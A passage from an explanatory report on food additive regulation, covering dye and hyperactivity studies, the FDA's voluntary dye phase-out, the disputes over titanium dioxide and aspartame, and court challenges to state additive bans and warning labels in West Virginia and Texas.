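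### Disputes over quality, mixtures and genes

IACM, the color makers' trade group, commented at length on California's draft report and rejected the final conclusions. It called the science inconclusive and argued that a warning would mislead consumers and undermine their confidence in safe food. It added that American labels already list every dye by name, so parents of sensitive children can avoid them. The labels help parents who already suspect dyes but do little for those who have never heard that dyes might affect behavior.

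Independent scientists have also disagreed about how to summarize the trials. In *Diet and ADHD, Reviewing the Evidence*, Pelsser, Frankena and colleagues (2017) noted that three recent reviews of diet and ADHD had reached different conclusions, which they attributed to differences in the studies and children covered. In a 2012 meta-analysis that OEHHA relied on, Nigg and colleagues estimated that dyes may affect symptoms in about 8% of children with ADHD. The estimated effects were a sixth to a third as large as those of ADHD medicines. They shrank when Nigg and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that trials that found no effect had gone unpublished, although several remained statistically significant.

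Studies of mixtures remain a problem for regulators who have to act on one dye at a time. Only three of the six Southampton dyes are among the seven that OEHHA reviewed: tartrazine (Yellow No. 5), sunset yellow (Yellow No. 6) and allura red. Four of the six trials that tested tartrazine alone found an effect. In one trial, children's behavior worsened as the dose rose from 1 to 50 milligrams a day, but two others that compared doses found no clear pattern. The evidence against tartrazine is therefore more direct than the evidence against the other dyes, and the FDA would have difficulty using it to remove a blue or green dye.

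The Southampton team also looked for genetic reasons why some children react more than others. Their final report to the Food Standards Agency, *Chronic and acute effects of artificial colourings and preservatives on children's behaviour* (Stevenson, Sonuga-Barke and Warner, 2007), linked stronger reactions to versions of a gene that helps the body break down histamine, a chemical that also carries signals in the brain. The link appeared among children who drank more than 85% of the juice. It offers a possible mechanism, which EFSA thought was missing, but the team tested several genes, and OEHHA wanted other researchers to repeat the work. Neither prior hyperactivity, sex nor social background predicted which children would react, so parents have no simple way to tell in advance whether their child will.

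### What happened after the European label

The EU never banned the six dyes, but the warning label seems to have led manufacturers to remove many of them from food. According to CSPI (2022), manufacturers in Europe color their products with vegetable extracts and so avoid the warning. CSPI campaigns against the dyes and gives no count of products, so the size of the change is uncertain. The effect is plausible, though, because a company that can switch colors has little reason to print a warning about children on its sweets. Saccharin's makers had no substitute, so they printed the American warning.

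If this is right, the label worked mainly by changing what manufacturers did, and may have protected children whose parents never read it. A weak scientific finding would also have had nearly the effect of a ban on some products, though no regulator had to show that the dyes were unsafe.

### The FDA's voluntary phase-out

On April 22, 2025, the FDA announced that it would work with industry to remove six synthetic dyes from American food by the end of 2026: Red No. 40, Yellow No. 5, Yellow No. 6, Blue No. 1, Blue No. 2 and Green No. 3. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called the dyes "poisonous compounds". The FDA commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, cited concern about childhood diabetes, obesity, depression and ADHD. The trials that California reviewed are relevant to ADHD but not to diabetes or obesity.

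The agency did not use its legal powers against the six dyes. Kennedy said at a press conference that the government had an "understanding" with the industry and was not issuing a ban, according to CSPI's *FDA's 'plan' to remove food dyes*. All six dyes remain approved. The only approvals the FDA has moved to revoke under the initiative are those for Orange B and Citrus Red No. 2, because industry had abandoned both dyes, according to FDA (2026). The agency has also approved several replacement colors from natural sources, although an objection has held up one of them, beetroot red.

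This approach spares the FDA a formal proceeding in which it would have to defend a disputed reading of small behavioral effects, and it lets companies start replacing dyes without waiting for the outcome. But companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. CSPI pointed out soon after the announcement that Mars, the maker of M&M's, had promised in 2016 to remove dyes from all its products and later backed out.

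The deadline has already moved to the end of 2027, according to the FDA's public list of commitments, *Tracking Food Industry Pledges to Remove Petroleum Based Food Dyes*. In late November 2026, 12 of the list's 32 entries were complete and 20 were in progress. Progress has sped up since early in the year, when The Food Institute's *The Latest in the War on Food Dyes* counted four completed pledges out of 23. Nestlé USA finished removing the dyes from its food and drinks in June (Doering, 2026, *Nestlé USA removes artificial colors in all US food and beverages*), and Campbell's followed in August.

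The count of 12 overstates the change. One completed entry belongs to J.T.M. Food Group, which does not use the dyes. PepsiCo's covers new, colorless versions of Cheetos and Doritos, while the dyed originals stay on sale. Mars completed its pledge by offering some products without synthetic dyes, which is much less than it promised in 2016. Several of the pledges still in progress come from trade associations. One of these, the Consumer Brands Association, promised an end to the dyes in school meals by the 2026 school year, but for other products it promised only to "encourage" manufacturers to stop by the end of 2027. The American Bakers Association set a deadline of December 2028, a year past the FDA's target.

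The list also omits companies that have promised nothing. CSPI's *Synthetic Dyes Corporate Commitment Tracker*, last updated in April 2026, reports that the National Confectioners Association declined the FDA's request and said its members would follow regulatory guidance, which CSPI takes to mean they will keep using dyes until the FDA bans them. Candy makers' decisions matter more than most because over half of the confectionery sold by the largest American manufacturers contained dyes in 2020. Companies that sell cereals, soups and frozen food have gone furthest in removing dyes voluntarily, while the least progress has been in sweets, which the Southampton team used to describe its doses.

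Companies that want to switch face a shortage of replacements. The American phase-out could raise demand for natural colors by as much as 500%, according to *Big Food's colour promises are colliding with supply chain reality* (Hyslop, 2026). Customer demand may justify the expense of switching. A survey reported in *FDA tracks progress as brands ditch artificial colors* (Inklebarger, 2026) found that 67% of Americans were concerned about synthetic colors. *How the shift away from artificial dyes is impacting food sales* (Zimmerman, 2026) described a report by the confectioners' own association and the research institute RTI International, which found that sales of naturally colored products had grown faster than sales of dyed ones. The comparison cannot show that the colors caused the difference, since the two groups of products may also differ in price, brand and advertising. New state laws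 restricting the dyes also give companies a reason to switch and, unlike the FDA's request, are binding.

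## Titanium dioxide and aspartame: the same studies, different verdicts

Manufacturers use titanium dioxide, a white powder, to brighten chewing gum, candy, icing and white sauces. Like the synthetic dyes, it changes only how food looks. The European Union banned it from food in 2022, after its scientific advisers concluded that they could no longer consider it safe. Reviewers in Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand examined largely the same evidence and disagreed with that conclusion, as did JECFA, the United Nations expert committee on additives. In 2023 JECFA also appeared to contradict the World Health Organization's cancer agency about the sweetener aspartame, but the two bodies were mostly answering different questions.

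### The French rat study

For decades titanium dioxide worried few regulators, because nearly all of it passes through the gut unabsorbed. In 1979 the US National Cancer Institute reported that rats and mice fed it for 103 weeks did not develop unusual numbers of tumors. The highest dose for rats was 2,500 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

Bettini, Boutet-Robinet and colleagues (2017), in *Food-grade TiO2 impairs intestinal and systemic immune homeostasis*, reported a more worrying result. The French team used ultrasound to break up clumps of commercial food-grade powder in water. Male rats drank 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for 100 days. Four of the 11 treated rats had one to three aberrant crypt foci in the colon, which are clusters of abnormal glands that can be an early step toward cancer. None of the 12 controls had any. If the powder had no effect, the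 chance that all four affected rats would be in the treated group is about one in 27.

In a second experiment, the team first gave rats a chemical that causes colon cancer. The same dose of titanium dioxide then raised the number of large clusters from about 35 to 45 per colon, while a dose 50 times smaller had no effect. The team found no DNA damage in the immune tissue of the gut after a week of treatment.

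The dose was unusually close to what people eat. Bettini and colleagues cited estimates that American and British children under ten eat 1 to 3 milligrams of titanium dioxide per kilogram of body weight a day, and JECFA later used 10 milligrams per kilogram as a cautious estimate for heavy consumers. Critics could not dismiss the result as they had dismissed the saccharin studies, by calculating that a person would have to drink hundreds of cans to get the same dose.

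But the experiment was small, used only males and ended before tumors could have developed. In 2019 the Dutch food safety agency saw a sign that the powder promoted tumors, but called this kind of research exploratory because it did not follow international test guidelines, according to *Safety and efficacy of a feed additive consisting of titanium dioxide*. Two later studies did not reproduce the lesions. In one, rats ate up to 236 milligrams per kilogram a day in their feed for 100 days, although technical problems kept the researchers from examining the whole colon. In the other, which manufacturers commissioned, rats ate up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day for about four months, and pathologists who examined the entire lining of the colon found no clusters.

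### EFSA's reversal

France suspended sales of food containing titanium dioxide from January 2020, before the rest of the EU acted. *The Intestinal Barrier*, a review of particles in the diet, dates the French ban to January 2021, probably because the government renewed the suspension after its first year. Late in 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to apply the precautionary principle and remove the additive from the permitted list.

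In 2016, EFSA had found no concern about DNA damage or cancer. In 2018 it examined the French rat study and three others and saw no reason to reopen its opinion. EFSA (2019) then judged that a new review by the French food safety agency contained no major finding that would overturn its position.

EFSA changed its position in May 2021, when its additives panel concluded that titanium dioxide "can no longer be considered as safe" (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021, *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*). The change was due partly to new studies and partly to EFSA's 2018 guidance on nanotechnology, which had been widened to cover ordinary materials that contain some nanoparticles, meaning particles smaller than 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Food-grade titanium dioxide contains some, so the panel now treated studies of purpose-made titanium dioxide nanoparticles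 as relevant to the additive.

The share of nanoparticles in titanium dioxide powder depends on whether one weighs the particles or counts them. In 2016 EFSA put the share at less than 3.2% by weight. In JECFA's data, it was between 11% and 45% by number. Both can be right, because a particle's weight is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so a 50-nanometer particle weighs 1/64 as much as a 200-nanometer one. A powder with 36 of the 50-nanometer particles for every 64 of the 200-nanometer ones is 36% nanoparticles by number but less than 1% by weight.

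The panel concluded that titanium dioxide particles can break strands of DNA and damage chromosomes, but not cause gene mutations. The results did not clearly depend on the particles' size, crystal form or clumping, so the panel could not name a size above which they were harmless. It also could not tell whether there was a safe threshold, which an acceptable daily intake assumes, so EFSA could not set an acceptable intake. The panel found no harm to organs, fertility or development at doses up to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram a day. But it thought that some findings on inflammation, the immune system and the nervous system, along with the colon lesions in the French rats, might indicate harm.

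EFSA's panel also worried about build-up, estimating that absorbed particles have a half-life of 200 to 450 days and that mice absorb at most about 0.5% of what they eat. With a 450-day half-life, the body eventually holds about 650 times the amount it absorbs each day, which at 0.5% absorption is a little more than three days' intake. JECFA later put absorption in rats below 0.00075%, based on an unpublished 2022 laboratory report that EFSA's panel could not have seen. With the same half-life, that would leave less than a hundredth of one day's intake in the body. But the study measured titanium in the blood after a single dose, so it could have missed particles lodged in the gut wall, where Bettini and colleagues had found them.

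The Commission removed titanium dioxide from the permitted list in January 2022 and gave manufacturers six months to comply, as Just Food reported.

### The contrary reviews

In the same month, the UK's Committee on Toxicity issued an interim view that the weight of evidence did not support EFSA's conclusions. The Food Standards Agency then began its own review, according to *Review of titanium dioxide as a food additive* by FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand. FSANZ also reassessed the additive in response to EFSA and disagreed. Its *Titanium Dioxide as a Food Additive* (2022) noted that long use had produced no reports of adverse effects. This is weak evidence, because colon cancer is common and slow to develop, and people who had it would not think to report a food such as chewing gum as the cause.

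Health Canada's *State of the Science of Titanium Dioxide (TiO2) as a Food Additive* (June 2022) found no conclusive evidence that the additive was a concern for human health. Health Canada could draw on studies that appeared after EFSA's opinion and addressed some of its uncertainties, according to *Health Canada Review of Titanium Dioxide*, a summary by IACM, the color makers' trade group.

JECFA considered titanium dioxide in the autumn of 2023. Its *Evaluation of certain food additives* reports no identifiable hazard from titanium dioxide in food and again no need for a numerical limit. At least two people, Diane Benford and Maria José Frutos Fernández, are listed in both this report and EFSA's opinion, so different expertise is a poor explanation for the disagreement.

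### Clumps and unresolved doubt

The reviewers disagreed mainly about which test materials represent the powder that people eat. JECFA set aside most studies of purpose-made nanoparticles because they are made by different methods and are generally much smaller than the particles in food. EFSA agreed in part, giving little weight to studies of particles under 30 nanometers. JECFA also noted that the harms attributed to the food-grade powder came largely from experiments with ultrasonically dispersed suspensions, like the one the French rats drank. In food, titanium dioxide tends to clump.

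JECFA saw the clumping as a reason to doubt the studies that found lesions, but EFSA's panel saw it as a reason to doubt the two that found none. If rats eat the powder in dry feed, the nanoparticles may stay inside clumps, and it was unclear how many free nanoparticles had reached the colon in those two studies.

An experiment could settle much of this by measuring how many free nanoparticles reach the human gut after someone eats candy or white sauce. Bettini and colleagues showed that particles they had already separated did not clump again inside the rat, but they did not show that the particles separate in food. JECFA pointed out that scientists have no agreed method for extracting the particles from food and measuring them.

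Some critics think EFSA had no good reason to worry about nanoparticles. *Nano-ghosts*, a scientific critique, argues that EFSA's assessment was biased toward a largely fictional nano fraction. The manufacturers' association told FoodIngredientsFirst that EFSA had applied its new guidance in an "unusual and inconsistent" way (*Titanium dioxide discord*). Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences later tested very small titanium dioxide particles for the kinds of DNA damage that concerned EFSA and found no toxic effects from swallowing them (Food Safety Magazine, *Study supports food safety of titanium dioxide, addresses data gaps*). This is evidence against EFSA's concern, although other animal studies continue to report inflammation and a thinner protective lining in the gut (*Ultra-processed food ingredients as environmental contributors to chronic diseases and cancer*).

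The second disagreement is about how to treat the remaining doubt. EFSA wrote that it could not rule out a concern about DNA damage. JECFA found no "convincing evidence" of such damage, and Health Canada found no "conclusive" evidence of harm. All three statements can be true at once, but EFSA counted unclear evidence against the additive and the other two did not.

The doubt is hard to remove because toxicologists designed the standard DNA tests for chemicals that dissolve. The bacterial mutation test doesn't work for nanoparticles because bacteria cannot take them in. Animals absorb so little of the powder that a negative result may mean only that the particles never reached the tissue. JECFA acknowledged these problems but gave more weight to the two-year feeding studies, in which neither rats nor mice developed extra tumors. That was sensible, since cancer is the outcome the DNA tests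 are meant to predict. But animal groups of ordinary size cannot reveal a small rise in tumors, and EFSA's panel objected that nobody had run a suitable cancer study on the nanoparticles.

EFSA's approach is awkward because an additive can lose its approval when scientists lack a good way to test it. Defenders can answer that this follows from placing the burden of proof on manufacturers. The threshold formula supports them in this case, because people lose very little when their icing is slightly less white, so a ban can be the better choice even if harm is unlikely. But that argument depends on weighing the additive's benefits against its risks, which EFSA's panel did not do.

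### A separate dispute about inhaled dust

The EU's courts have also ruled on titanium dioxide, in cases about inhaling the powder. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classes inhaled titanium dioxide as possibly carcinogenic because it caused lung cancer in rats. In 2019 the European Commission classified titanium dioxide powders containing at least 1% particles of 10 micrometers or less as suspected carcinogens by inhalation, which triggered warning labels. The EU's General Court annulled that classification in November 2022, and the Court of Justice rejected the appeals in August 2025. Because these judgments concern chemical labeling and inhalation, they neither overturned the EU's ban on titanium dioxide in food nor settled whether swallowing it is safe.

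### The American petition

The United States allows titanium dioxide to make up as much as 1% of a food's weight. Labels can list it as "artificial color", so shoppers who want to avoid it may be unable to tell which products contain it.

In Environmental Defense Fund's *New color additive petition* (2023), four advocacy groups asked the FDA on March 13 to withdraw its approval of titanium dioxide. The FDA filed the petition on April 14. The law gives the agency 180 days to decide, the groups noted in CSPI's *Public health groups urge FDA to cancel approval of titanium dioxide*, so a decision was due by October 11. In August 2025 the FDA said it was taking steps to speed up its review. Its list of chemicals under review, current to May 12, 2026, still showed titanium dioxide under scientific assessment and recorded no action.

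Meanwhile, FDA's *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods* objects that some of the tests EFSA considered used unrepresentative materials or dosed animals in ways that have little to do with eating. It also cites the feeding studies that found no cancer. If FDA is right about those studies, the Delaney Clause doesn't apply, and the agency must judge the petition by the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. In principle that standard counts doubt against the additive, much as EFSA did, but titanium dioxide already has a permanent listing, so delay keeps it on sale, as it did for Red No. 3 in candy.

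### Aspartame and the two questions

Aspartame has sweetened diet drinks, chewing gum and other products since the 1980s. In July 2023 two expert groups, IARC and JECFA, published their findings together in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023). IARC classified the sweetener as "possibly carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2B), and JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

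The limit for a 70-kilogram adult is 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet soda contains 200 to 300 milligrams of aspartame, so the adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit, assuming none from other food. A 20-kilogram child would reach the limit at roughly 3 to 4 cans.

IARC assessed the hazard, meaning the strength of the evidence that aspartame can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assessed the risk at the amounts people consume.

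IARC and JECFA nearly agreed on the human evidence. IARC generally uses Group 2B when evidence of cancer in people is "limited, but not convincing" or when the evidence in animals is convincing, but not both. JECFA also called the human evidence "not convincing".

That evidence came from studies that followed large groups of people and compared liver cancer rates between those who drank more artificially sweetened drinks and those who drank fewer. Some comparisons suggested a higher risk for those who drank more. But diet drinks can contain other sweeteners, and people who choose them are more likely to have diabetes or obesity, which raise the risk of liver cancer. A WHO official called for longer studies that ask participants about their diet more than once.

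The animal evidence was more contentious. In the 2000s, researchers at the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer laboratory, reported more lymphomas and leukemias in rats that ate aspartame. They kept the rats until they died naturally instead of stopping at two years, which gives late tumors time to appear but also lets the diseases of old age complicate the diagnosis. EFSA and other critics argued that lung infections in the colony probably explained many of the apparent lymphomas. IARC and JECFA differed slightly on the animal evidence. IARC's experts called it limited, while JECFA found no convincing evidence of harm in either animals or people, according to Ireland's food safety authority (FSAI, 2023).

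A judgment about those rats could matter far more under American law than it did for IARC or JECFA. If the FDA accepted that aspartame had caused the tumors, the Delaney Clause would require it to ban the sweetener, regardless of how many cans people drink.

### What the EU's division of labor achieved

EU law assigns scientific assessment to EFSA and the decision to the Commission, member governments and Parliament. JECFA also separates these roles. At its 2023 meeting on titanium dioxide, a WHO official reminded the experts that risk managers, not risk assessors, must decide what uncertainty means for policy.

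The arrangement had advantages. EFSA published its reasons in enough detail for outsiders to find exactly where they disagreed. The process also produced evidence. In January 2017 the Commission called for new data on titanium dioxide, and manufacturers committed to deliver a large reproductive study by June 2020. Makers of brominated vegetable oil, whose American permission had no end date, never faced such a deadline. Although France and the European Parliament wanted faster action, the Commission waited for EFSA's opinion before it imposed an EU-wide ban.

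EU law permits only additives that pose no safety concern, so once EFSA's panel had declared titanium dioxide no longer safe, the Commission had little left to decide. Whether unresolved doubt should remove a product from the market is a political question of values, but under this arrangement the panel in effect answered it in a scientific opinion. Food Safety Magazine wrote that EFSA had banned titanium dioxide, which is legally wrong but close to what happened. With the synthetic dyes, by contrast, EFSA saw no need to change the intake limits, and legislators required a warning anyway.

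The division of labor also gave the EU no automatic way to respond when other expert bodies disagreed. After Health Canada's review, the manufacturers' association asked the Commission to seek an updated opinion from EFSA. The association has to persuade officials to reopen the question, as Abbott did with cyclamate.

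## State bans and warning labels in court

American states can also restrict food additives, and since 2023 they have often done so before the FDA. They had enacted 17 bills on chemicals in food by November 2025, according to *New FLPC Report Analyzes the Breadth of State Authority to Regulate Additives* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Food Law and Policy Clinic. Federal judges have since blocked parts of two state laws, in West Virginia and Texas. Disputed evidence was enough to justify West Virginia's ban, but it weakened Texas's case for making manufacturers print a warning.

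### Why the states acted

The FDA's slowness was the main complaint. The petition against titanium dioxide is more than three years old, and the agency allowed Red No. 3 in candy for 35 years after ending its use in lipstick. Because of the GRAS exemption, some ingredients have never had a federal review. A state legislature can ban the sale of a substance within its borders without waiting for the FDA. FoodNavigator-USA's *FRESH Act of 2026 explained* (2026) describes state laws as often filling a gap left by slow federal action.

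Campaigners on both the left and the right pressed for the laws. The advocacy groups Environmental Working Group and Consumer Reports sponsored California's 2023 act. According to Food Safety Magazine, lawmakers behind more recent state laws have cited "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), the movement associated with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. As a result, Democratic California and Republican West Virginia have both legislated against the same dyes.

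### What the laws require

From January 1, 2027, California's Food Safety Act, AB 418, bans the sale of food containing Red No. 3, brominated vegetable oil, the flour improver potassium bromate or the preservative propylparaben. Violators face civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a first offense and $10,000 for each later one. Supporters relied heavily on the fact that the European Union already kept all four substances out of food, apart from Red No. 3 in cocktail cherries. A second act, AB 2316, removes six other dyes from public school food from December 31, 2027. The evidence for it was stronger, because the legislature had already commissioned OEHHA's review of the dyes and children's behavior. Neither act orders further research or sets a date for reconsidering its list.

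West Virginia enacted HB 2354 on March 24, 2025. The state had long banned food containing ingredients "poisonous or injurious to the health", and the new law classified seven synthetic dyes and two preservatives, propylparaben and butylated hydroxyanisole (BHA), as such ingredients. The ban on sales starts on January 1, 2028, with an exception for anyone selling less than $5,000 of such food a month. A separate provision removed the seven dyes from school meals on August 1, 2025.

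The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the evidence that legislators heard. Lisa Lefferts, who had co-written the petition on solvents, presented a committee with the Southampton trial, the 2012 meta-analysis by Nigg and colleagues, and the 27 trials in OEHHA's review. The bill's sponsor, Adam Burkhammer, said the dyes were "feeding into hyperactivity and ADHD". That is a fair reading of the research for some children and some dyes, but the studies mainly examined dyes and gave little support for banning the preservatives. Another delegate said Japanese children live longer and healthier lives because their country rejects these additives, but Japan permits all seven dyes. The law requires no studies and has no review date.

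Section 9 of Texas's SB 25, which became law in June 2025, requires a warning label on food containing any of 44 ingredients. The label must say that the food contains an ingredient that regulators in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom do not recommend eating. The rule applies to labels that companies develop or copyright from January 1, 2027.

The legislature relied mostly on the decisions of those foreign regulators as evidence. Texas legislators also complained that companies sold Froot Loops and ketchup with different ingredients abroad. An official analysis by the Texas Senate described the list as ingredients banned in all four places. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that very few are. The Chamber represents business, but it is right about titanium dioxide, which is on the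 list. The EU has banned it, and regulators in the other three places have declined to.

Section 9 requires no new research or periodic review, but it cancels the warning for any ingredient that the FDA or the Department of Agriculture prohibits, sets conditions on or determines to be safe. The state's health department has said that the rule excludes ingredients that the federal agencies consider safe or that are GRAS. Davis Wright Tremaine's *2026 Food Regulatory Update* (2026) points out that this could leave the warning applying mainly to ingredients that are illegal to use in the United States.

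Instead of a warning label, Louisiana's SB 14 requires a QR code that links to an online disclosure and information about FDA approval. Arkansas banned only potassium bromate and propylparaben.

| Law | Measure | Starts | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 418 | Bans four additives | January 1, 2027 | No known injunction |
| California AB 2316 | Removes six dyes from school food | December 31, 2027 | No known injunction |
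| West Virginia HB 2354, schools | Removes seven dyes from school meals | August 1, 2025 | In force |
| West Virginia HB 2354, all food | Bans seven dyes and two preservatives | January 1, 2028 | Blocked, under appeal |
| Texas SB 25, Section 9 | Requires a warning on 44 ingredients | Labels from January 1, 2027 | Blocked for four trade groups and their members, under appeal |
| Louisiana SB 14 | Requires a QR code | January 1, 2028 | No known challenge |

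### The West Virginia ban

The International Association of Color Manufacturers (IACM), a trade group, sued in October 2025. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the group argued that the ban was arbitrary because the FDA had certified the dyes as safe decades earlier. It challenged the ban on six of the seven dyes, leaving out Red No. 3, whose approval the FDA had already revoked. On December 23 Judge Irene Berger rejected two of the group's three claims but granted a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement while the case continues.

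The first claim was that singling out these dyes violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A law that regulates business usually survives such a claim if there is any plausible reason for it, and the challenger must disprove every conceivable reason. Berger relied on a 1981 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld Minnesota's ban on plastic milk containers, despite impressive evidence that the ban would waste energy and add to solid waste. She reasoned that the legislature might have been wrong about the dyes, but their safety was "at least debatable", which was enough to defeat the claim. The statute did not need to contain scientific findings.

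This test sets a very low standard of evidence for a ban. Under the 1958 law, manufacturers must prove safety to the FDA. To overturn a state ban, they must also show that the state had no rational ground for disagreeing with the FDA. The Southampton trial and OEHHA's review easily supply such a ground.

IACM also called the law a bill of attainder, a legislative act that punishes particular people without a trial. Berger answered that the law applies to "whoever" sells the food, and that the state must convict offenders in court before it can fine or jail them.

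The vagueness claim succeeded. A criminal law must tell people what it forbids and give officials some standard for enforcing it. Judge Berger objected to the word "including" before the list, which implied that other substances could also count as poisonous or injurious. That phrase had caused little trouble when people took it to mean substances like arsenic. Once the legislature applied it to dyes that the FDA allows, manufacturers could not tell what else it covered. Berger asked whether a single study or one parent's complaint would be enough for the health department to add another color. A company that replaced Red No. 40 with a different color might find that the state considered the replacement poisonous too.

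The state replied that the listed dyes were clearly banned, and IACM conceded this. Berger cited a Supreme Court ruling that a law can be vague even if some cases obviously fall within it. Her reasoning is convincing for colors that are not on the list, but less so for the nine listed substances, whose sellers knew they were banned. The injunction still bars the health department from enforcing the ban on those nine. The defect looks easy to repair. The legislature could remove most of the vagueness argument by deleting "including" and banning the named substances in a separate sentence, without any stronger evidence about hyperactivity.

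Berger also had to find that waiting for a final judgment would cause irreparable harm. One IACM member, AmeriColor, said complying would cost it millions of dollars, which it could not recover from the state. West Virginia answered that the company's sales there were $25,000, or 0.3% of its revenue. Berger noted that this figure left out food makers who use AmeriColor's dyes in products they sell in the state.

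The injunction does not affect school meals. On January 22, 2026, West Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and briefs were due in March and April, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Food Litigation Watch* (2025). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

### The Texas warning

Four trade associations challenged the Texas warning in December 2025. Their main argument was that it was compelled speech, a message that the government forces a private party to state. The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, and American courts apply one of three tests to such requirements, depending on the message:

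- The most lenient, from *Zauderer* (1985), covers disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.
- The intermediate test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), applies to commercial speech. The state needs a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest without going much further than necessary.
- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Few laws pass it.

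On February 11, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas concluded in its *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that strict scrutiny probably applied, because companies had to repeat the state's warning word for word. Texas had made no real attempt to pass that test. The lenient test did not apply because the warning was controversial. The court held that the law would fail the intermediate test too. It accepted that Texas had a substantial interest in its citizens' health, but found that the state could have run its own advertising campaign and had not shown that one would be ineffective.

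The disagreement among regulators therefore hurt Texas, whereas West Virginia's ban had survived the equal protection claim because the question was debatable. This is odd from a public health point of view, since a warning, unlike a ban, leaves consumers free to buy the product. The legal reason is that the Constitution strongly protects speech but gives very little protection to the sale of a particular dye.

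The Goldwater Institute (2025), a libertarian-leaning group that supported the industry, compared the case to a California warning that glyphosate, a weedkiller, causes cancer. IARC had classed glyphosate as a probable carcinogen, but federal regulators disagreed. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected the warning because it favored one side of an unresolved scientific debate, even though most of its statements were literally true. The institute also quoted the Texas provision's author, who hoped companies would "remove the harmful ingredients" to avoid the label. The EU's warning about dyes seems to have led European manufacturers to do this, which may have been that label's main benefit. In the American court, opponents used the same goal as evidence that Texas wanted to manipulate people rather than inform them.

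The warning was harder to defend because, as the Chamber of Commerce pointed out, it does not identify the ingredient, the country or the reason for concern. A shopper could not tell whether the EU had banned a whitener or Canada had merely never approved a preservative. A label that named the ingredient and accurately stated which authority had banned it would have a better chance under the lenient test, though a court might still find it one-sided if it left out the FDA's view. Louisiana's QR code partly avoids that objection by linking to information about FDA approval.

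The associations were less successful on their other claims. They argued on two grounds that federal law pre-empted, or displaced, Section 9. First, federal law prohibits false or misleading labels, so a company that printed a misleading warning would break it. Second, Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 to make labels uniform, so that companies would not need 50 versions. Texas answered that the 1990 act bars courts from inferring pre-emption from it. The court was not persuaded that either federal law displaced Section 9, "particularly in light of the presumption against preemption" (quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Court temporarily blocks enforcement of Texas SB 25's warning label requirement*). The law firm Covington noted that the court did not decide whether the warning was misleading, so the first argument could return. The court also found it too early to call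 the cancellation clause unconstitutionally vague.

The order protects only the four associations and their members, but Covington doubted that Texas would pursue anyone else. Texas appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where industry groups filed supporting briefs on August 10, 2026, and the case still appears to be pending. Van Laack (2026) explained in *Federal Court Preliminarily Enjoins Texas Labeling Law* that the injunction stays in force during an appeal. The associations' members therefore will not have to print the warning when the rule takes effect on January 1. Texas faces an unfavorable precedent from 2024, when the Fifth Circuit blocked health warnings that the state had required on pornographic websites, partly because a public information campaign would have been less burdensome. Texas can try to distinguish that case by pointing to the foreign decisions behind its food label, since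 no regulator had confirmed the risk in the website case.

### Why California's act has been less exposed

Neither successful argument applies to AB 418. The act lists four substances by name and chemical registry number and has no general category that officials could extend, so a company can tell whether it complies by checking its own recipe. The act also does not require anyone to print a warning or make any other statement.

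Pre-emption is a weak argument against a ban like this. The federal food statute has no clause expressly pre-empting state additive bans, as Texas pointed out in its case, and courts presume that Congress did not displace traditional state powers over health. IACM did not include a pre-emption claim in its West Virginia suit. The Food Law and Policy Clinic's full report, *State Regulation of Food Additives and Chemicals* (2025), identifies a greater pre-emption risk for state warning labels, which could conflict with federal rules on meat and poultry or with federal statements that a food is healthy.

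A third possible challenge, which the Texas plaintiffs raised, is that state rules burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made this challenge harder to win in 2023, when it rejected the National Pork Producers Council's challenge to a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs. California may ban a product from its own market even if most producers are in other states, provided it doesn't favor local sellers.

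Industry also had less reason to sue after the FDA withdrew its approval of the oil and Red No. 3, because winning in court would not return either one to the national market. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weaker evidence of the act's legal strength than it first appears.

### Whether state bans move the FDA

California's ban on brominated vegetable oil probably did not cause the federal ban, although supporters of state laws often say that such laws force the federal government to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California ban, AB 418, on October 7, 2023, and the FDA proposed its own less than a month later. But the agency had commissioned its rat studies years earlier, and the results appeared in 2022, before legislators introduced the California bill. The FDA could also hardly have written a scientific proposal in four weeks. The state law may still have hurried the FDA's announcement.

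It is less clear whether California's ban on Red No. 3 prompted the FDA's. Consumer groups petitioned the FDA in October 2022, before the California bill existed, and the Delaney Clause gave the agency no lawful way to refuse. It ruled in January 2025, 15 months after California acted. The FDA had known about the rat tumors for decades, so the petition alone may not explain why it acted when it did. The federal deadline falls two weeks after California's, but the FDA set it at two years after its own order, so the closeness of the dates is weak evidence of California's influence.

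Propylparaben and titanium dioxide offer a rough comparison. Propylparaben is also on California's list, yet the National Agricultural Law Center described it as permitted under the GRAS exemption after the West Virginia ruling in December 2025. Titanium dioxide was in the original California bill, but legislators dropped it before the final vote, and the FDA has not decided the petition against it. The FDA banned two additives that California had banned, but it already had a federal reason to ban each of them. Without such a reason, California's ban on propylparaben has not been enough to bring about a federal one.

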